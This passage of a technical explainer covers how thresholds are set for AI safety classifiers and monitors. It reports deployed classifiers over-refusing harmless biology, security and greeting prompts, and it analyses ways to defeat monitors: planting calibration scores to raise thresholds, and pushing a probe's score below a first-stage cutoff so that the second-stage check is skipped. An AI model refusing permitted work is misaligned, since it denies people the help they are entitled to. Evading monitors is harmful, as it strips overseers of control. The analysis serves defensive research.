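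*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses a representation of network traffic that stays the same under a specified set of attacker changes, so those changes don't affect the score. A text detector could similarly ignore changes in spacing or capital letters, but no known representation stays the same under every rewording.

### Guarantees against altered calibration data

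If a detector has one threshold and an attacker may have changed up to k of its calibration scores, the true r-th highest score lies between the (r + k)-th and the (r − k)-th highest in the altered set. With 10,000 cases and a 0.1% budget, r is 10, so if k = 5, the true 10th-highest score lies between the 15th-highest and the fifth-highest in the altered set.

The operator must then decide which error to prevent. If the threshold is the 15th-highest score, planted scores can't cause extra missed attacks, because that score is never above the intended threshold. But if nobody tampered with the data, the false-positive rate averages 0.15%. Using the fifth-highest score keeps false positives within the budget, but the detector may miss more harm. If k is 10, the intended threshold has no finite upper limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) compute a narrower range by assuming that each altered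 case stays close to its original.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split the calibration data into groups, calibrate on each and combine the results by vote. A hash function (a fixed rule that turns data into a number) assigns each case to a group, so adding one case affects only one group. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, they produced lists of possible labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They could guarantee that over 93% of the lists would not lose a label even if an attacker had altered four calibration images.

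This method needs at least k(1/α − 1) calibration cases for k equal groups, where α is the error target. With 22 groups, that is 198 cases for a 10% target and 21,978 for a 0.1% target. At that minimum, each group's threshold is its highest score, which one planted case can raise. If alarms required a simple majority of groups, 11 planted cases, one in each of 11 groups, could silence the detector. An ordinary conformal threshold on the same 21,978 cases is the 21st-highest score, so it would take 21 planted cases to push it above every genuine score. At strict targets, splitting the data can therefore reduce the number of planted cases needed to defeat the detector.

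Sometimes the calibration scores come from many organizations or devices, and some may lie. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) describes a defense in which each contributor sends a histogram of its scores, and the system excludes contributors whose histograms are least like the others. In simulations with 100 contributors, the histograms of the 20 dishonest ones were clearly different from the rest. When the dishonest contributors reported only maximum scores, prediction intervals meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time were wider than necessary and contained it about 93% of the time. Filtering brought the rate back to about 90%.

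These attacks were crude because the dishonest contributors replaced all their scores. For a 0.1% false-positive target, an attacker can move the threshold by altering about 0.1% of all scores, which would barely change a histogram.

### Practical safeguards

Operators can make contamination harder by choosing calibration cases at random and limiting how many come from one account. If the operator samples 10,000 of a day's million exchanges, an attacker would need to send about 1,000 high-scoring messages to get ten into the sample. A per-account limit would force the attacker to spread those messages over many accounts. Reviewers can also check the content and origin of the highest-scoring cases, since their scores determine the threshold.

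Detectors that recalibrate while running need a limit on how far the threshold can move. With the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, for example, an attacker could make the threshold infinite by provoking a few false alarms in a row. A fixed maximum threshold prevents this. Limiting only the speed of change is weaker, because a limit of 5% a month still allows an 80% rise in a year. Before adopting a new threshold, the operator can also check how many stored harmful examples it still catches.

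A second detector helps most if it misses different attacks from the first. Suppose each detector misses 10% of attacks and either can raise the alarm. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. The detectors also have to split the false-positive budget, for example in half, which lowers each one's detection rate.

Many two-stage systems don't provide this protection, because the second detector checks only what the first one sends it. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that clears low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones and sends only those in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone. But if an attacker gets the probe's score below the lower threshold, the prompt never reaches the language model. Also sending the language model a random sample of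 cleared prompts would reveal some of these misses, but it would stop only the attacks in the sample.

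## What false-alarm rates do deployed detectors report?

Companies rarely publish the false-positive rates of deployed detectors. They more often publish flag rates, which count both true and false alarms. Anthropic's flag rates range from 0.036% of queries, for classifiers that look only for help with weapons, to just under 5% of sessions, for the broader safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. Biologists and security researchers can face far higher rates than these averages.

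### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues give the most detailed account. They compared four successive systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and set most thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This is a quantile threshold. Because some WildChat conversations may be harmful, the 0.1% is strictly a flag rate rather than a false-alarm rate.

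The last column of the table shows how many serious attacks hired testers found. An attack counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Threshold | Refused in production | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
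| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Larger one: 0.1% of WildChat when used alone | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Not stated | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they set the final system's thresholds. They calibrated their experimental versions to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so they may have done the same for the final system. They measured its 0.050% rate in a "shadow deployment" from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores.

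All four production rates were below 0.1%, so the thresholds set on WildChat did not cause the excess alarms that often follow a change of data. Calibrating on real conversations probably helped, since the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions often flagged far too many prompts from real users.

The paper contrasts the final 0.050% with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals after Anthropic added the classifiers, which Anthropic's announcement of the original system said was not statistically significant. The first row of the table also describes a version of the 2025 design, which had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came before the probe and the two-stage design.

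Smaller differences in the table mean little. The systems guarded different models at different times, so a change in users could explain why one refused 0.036% and another 0.050%. The security results are also uncertain, because one serious attack in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.6 in 198,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system.

### Two thresholds

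In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

and refuses if this exceeds a second threshold. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the classifier and 500 end in a refusal, so the second step clears 99% of what the probe escalates.

The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm there only triggers more computation. With the normally distributed scores from the rolling-window example (benign mean 0, harmful mean 4), a probe working alone would need a threshold of 3.29 to keep its false-positive rate at 0.05%, and it would miss 24% of harmful exchanges. With a threshold of 1.60, the probe escalates 5.5% of benign exchanges and misses only 0.8% of harmful ones. The combined score must then separate the escalated harmful exchanges from the escalated benign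 ones.

In the earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues used harmful examples instead of benign ones to set the first threshold at a level that flagged the vast majority of their testers' attacks. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. The small first classifier used a third as much compute as the large second one, so the whole system used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalating 5.5% of traffic cuts this to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

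The combined score also leads to better decisions than either detector alone. On the testers' attacks, the probe's ranking agreed less with the large classifier's ranking than the small classifier's ranking did. This suggests that the probe and the large classifier make different mistakes, so averaging their scores can cancel some of them. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used to measure success, so the result is somewhat optimistic, but equal weights worked almost as well.

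OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of GPT-5's first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. This classifier sends ordinary biology questions to the second stage by design, so a biologist's false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on the second stage.

### Removing isolated spikes

Cunningham and colleagues smooth the probe's token scores so that one spike is less likely to end a harmless reply. Suppose 15 tokens in a row have a logit of −4 and the next has a logit of 12. With a threshold of 0, the last token alone would stop the reply, but the average over all 16 is −3. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 1, the average of 1 still raises an alarm.

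In operation, they replace this 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which updates after each token:

new average = a × latest logit + (1 − a) × old average

This requires storing one number instead of the last 16 logits. With a = 1/8, the spike of 12 would raise the average from −4 to −2, and its effect would then fade.

They also weighted each token's training error in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's smoothed logit, so a token at 3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply therefore incurs a large penalty. The harmless opening of a harmful reply has almost no weight, so the probe doesn't learn to score innocent first sentences as harmful.

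Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks in tests that held the WildChat refusal rate at 0.1%. Smoothing lowers the highest benign scores, so a lower threshold gives the same refusal rate and catches more attacks. Detection was best with a window of around 16 tokens and worse with much shorter or longer ones.

### What a refusal rate can hide

The 0.050% refusal rate, or 500 refusals per million queries, limits how high the false-positive rate can be. Cunningham and colleagues do not report reviewing these refusals, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of them could have been mistakes.

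The average can also hide a heavy burden on a small group. If biologists sent 0.5% of all queries and received every refusal, the system would refuse 10% of their queries. A biologist who sent 20 queries a day would then get about two refusals a day, rather than the one every 100 days expected from the overall rate. There is some evidence of such a difference. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but they don't give the rates.

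### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

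The 5% rate is per session, so it is not directly comparable with 0.050% of queries. If a session had 20 exchanges and the classifiers fired independently on each, 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange, roughly five times the earlier rate rather than a hundred times. The classifiers also covered much more than weapons. False alarms did less harm than before because the user still got an answer, which is a reason to accept more of them.

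Users complained immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that the model was refusing harmless questions. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report about help with a security architect's résumé and a session in which the only user input was "hello!". Its headline misstates Anthropic's 5% figure, which covered every trigger, including correct ones. Complaints like these show that odd mistakes happened, but they don't measure how often.

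Outside testers found that the rate depended heavily on the subject. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of the firm's tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Such results can go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns after testing the model on harmless exam questions.

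Anthropic had expected many of these false alarms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign, as a "safety margin". With this margin, a slightly disguised attack may still be blocked. The robust conformal methods described earlier lower a threshold for the same reason, but they calculate the amount from a stated limit on what the attacker can change. Anthropic gives no such calculation and says only that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any previous launch.

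Anthropic made one classifier stricter within weeks. After Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic then restored it with a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic said the technique had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

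### Fewer alarms, or a narrower definition of harm?

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. For the update, the company rewrote its definitions of harmful and permitted content, listed benign uses in detail with help from experts, and retrained the classifier. Moving the threshold alone would have let through additional dangerous requests along with the harmless ones.

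Anthropic hasn't published the rates before and after the 85% reduction. If 2% of sessions had triggered the biology classifier before, for example, 0.3% would afterwards. Descriptions of what fell by 85% also differ. In August the figure referred to all biology-related switches, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. Only the version about benign requests describes a fall in false positives.

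A second figure, for cybersecurity, has a similar problem. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said in one passage that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and in another that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If half of the old interventions had been for that task, allowing it would have cut interventions by 50% without any change in the classifier's accuracy.

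Some alarms that obstruct legitimate work don't count as false positives. Anthropic classifies security requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign, where "dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it. A professional tester may therefore have every request blocked while the official false-positive rate stays at zero. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as part of the safety margin.

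The remedy for such users is access to models with fewer restrictions, which vetted biologists and security professionals can apply for. This resembles giving a group its own threshold, but it depends on checking who the user is. In September 2026, the life-sciences program had enrolled its first participants, the security program did not yet include Anthropic's most capable models, and everyone else still had the wider margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says its cyber safeguards should cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

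### How Google and Cisco choose thresholds

Kramár and colleagues at Google did not start from a false-positive budget. The weighted error that they minimized to set their probes' thresholds was

(50 × false-positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if each percentage point added to the false-positive rate raises the share of attacks caught by at least ten points. If one in 10,000 exchanges on a service is an attack, minimizing this error amounts to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

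The weighted rule lets the false-positive rate vary with the detector's quality. In the example with normal scores and a harmful mean of 4, it sets the threshold at 2.58, with 0.5% false positives and 92% detection. If the harmful mean is 2, the threshold falls to 2.15, false positives rise to 1.6% and detection drops to 44%. A quantile threshold would keep false positives at 0.5% but detect less than 44%. The weighted rule also needs harmful examples, so new kinds of attack can make its threshold out of date.

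Google's researchers gave harmless security questions a weight of 2 in their overall measure of error, so mistakes on them counted far less than those on ordinary prompts. The validation data included none of these questions, so they didn't affect the threshold. The probe selected for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of short security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the coding prompts and 14.1% of the security questions. The security percentages are consistent with a test set of 149 questions, so they are rough, but the difference in false-alarm rates between ordinary users and security specialists is much too large to be chance.

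Cisco prioritizes keeping false-alarm rates the same when it retrains a detector. In its example, if a customer chooses to block about one benign request in 1,000, an update should not silently change that to one in 200 or one in 20,000. The company converts each detector's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1%, 0.7 to 0.01% and 0.85 to 0.001%. With each release, it uses benign scores to recalculate the conversion, and customers keep their settings.

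Berlin, who designed the method, sorts n benign scores and assigns the k-th highest a false-positive rate of

(k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365)

with a slightly different formula for the highest and lowest scores. He then interpolates between them. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the threshold falls between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores, so it lies between the conformal threshold and the plain quantile. Its average false-positive rate is about 1.03%, compared with 1.00% and 1.10% for those two. The formula aims at the median rate instead of the average, and Berlin does not claim a conformal guarantee.

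For rates too low to estimate from the data, Berlin extends a straight line through the two highest scores. If the two highest of 1,000 scores were 0.90 and 0.80, the threshold would be 0.96 for a rate of 0.01% and 0.97 for 0.001%. A straight line is correct only if scores are evenly spread near their maximum, which corresponds to a tail index of −1. If the tail is longer, the detector will raise more false alarms than the scale indicates. Berlin acknowledges that these extended points add no statistical evidence.

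He tested the method on credit-card transactions, not AI traffic. He fitted it to 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured false-positive rates on another 139,315. The rates were 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%, against targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The last figure comes from only 13 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. Both groups came from a random split of one dataset, so the test shows that the conversion works when traffic stays the same. Cisco says customers still need fresh benign data and monitoring for drift.

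None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Cisco appears to have publicly described using a conformal threshold, or one based on extreme value theory, in a production safety detector. The conformal correction would barely change the threshold for companies with plenty of data.
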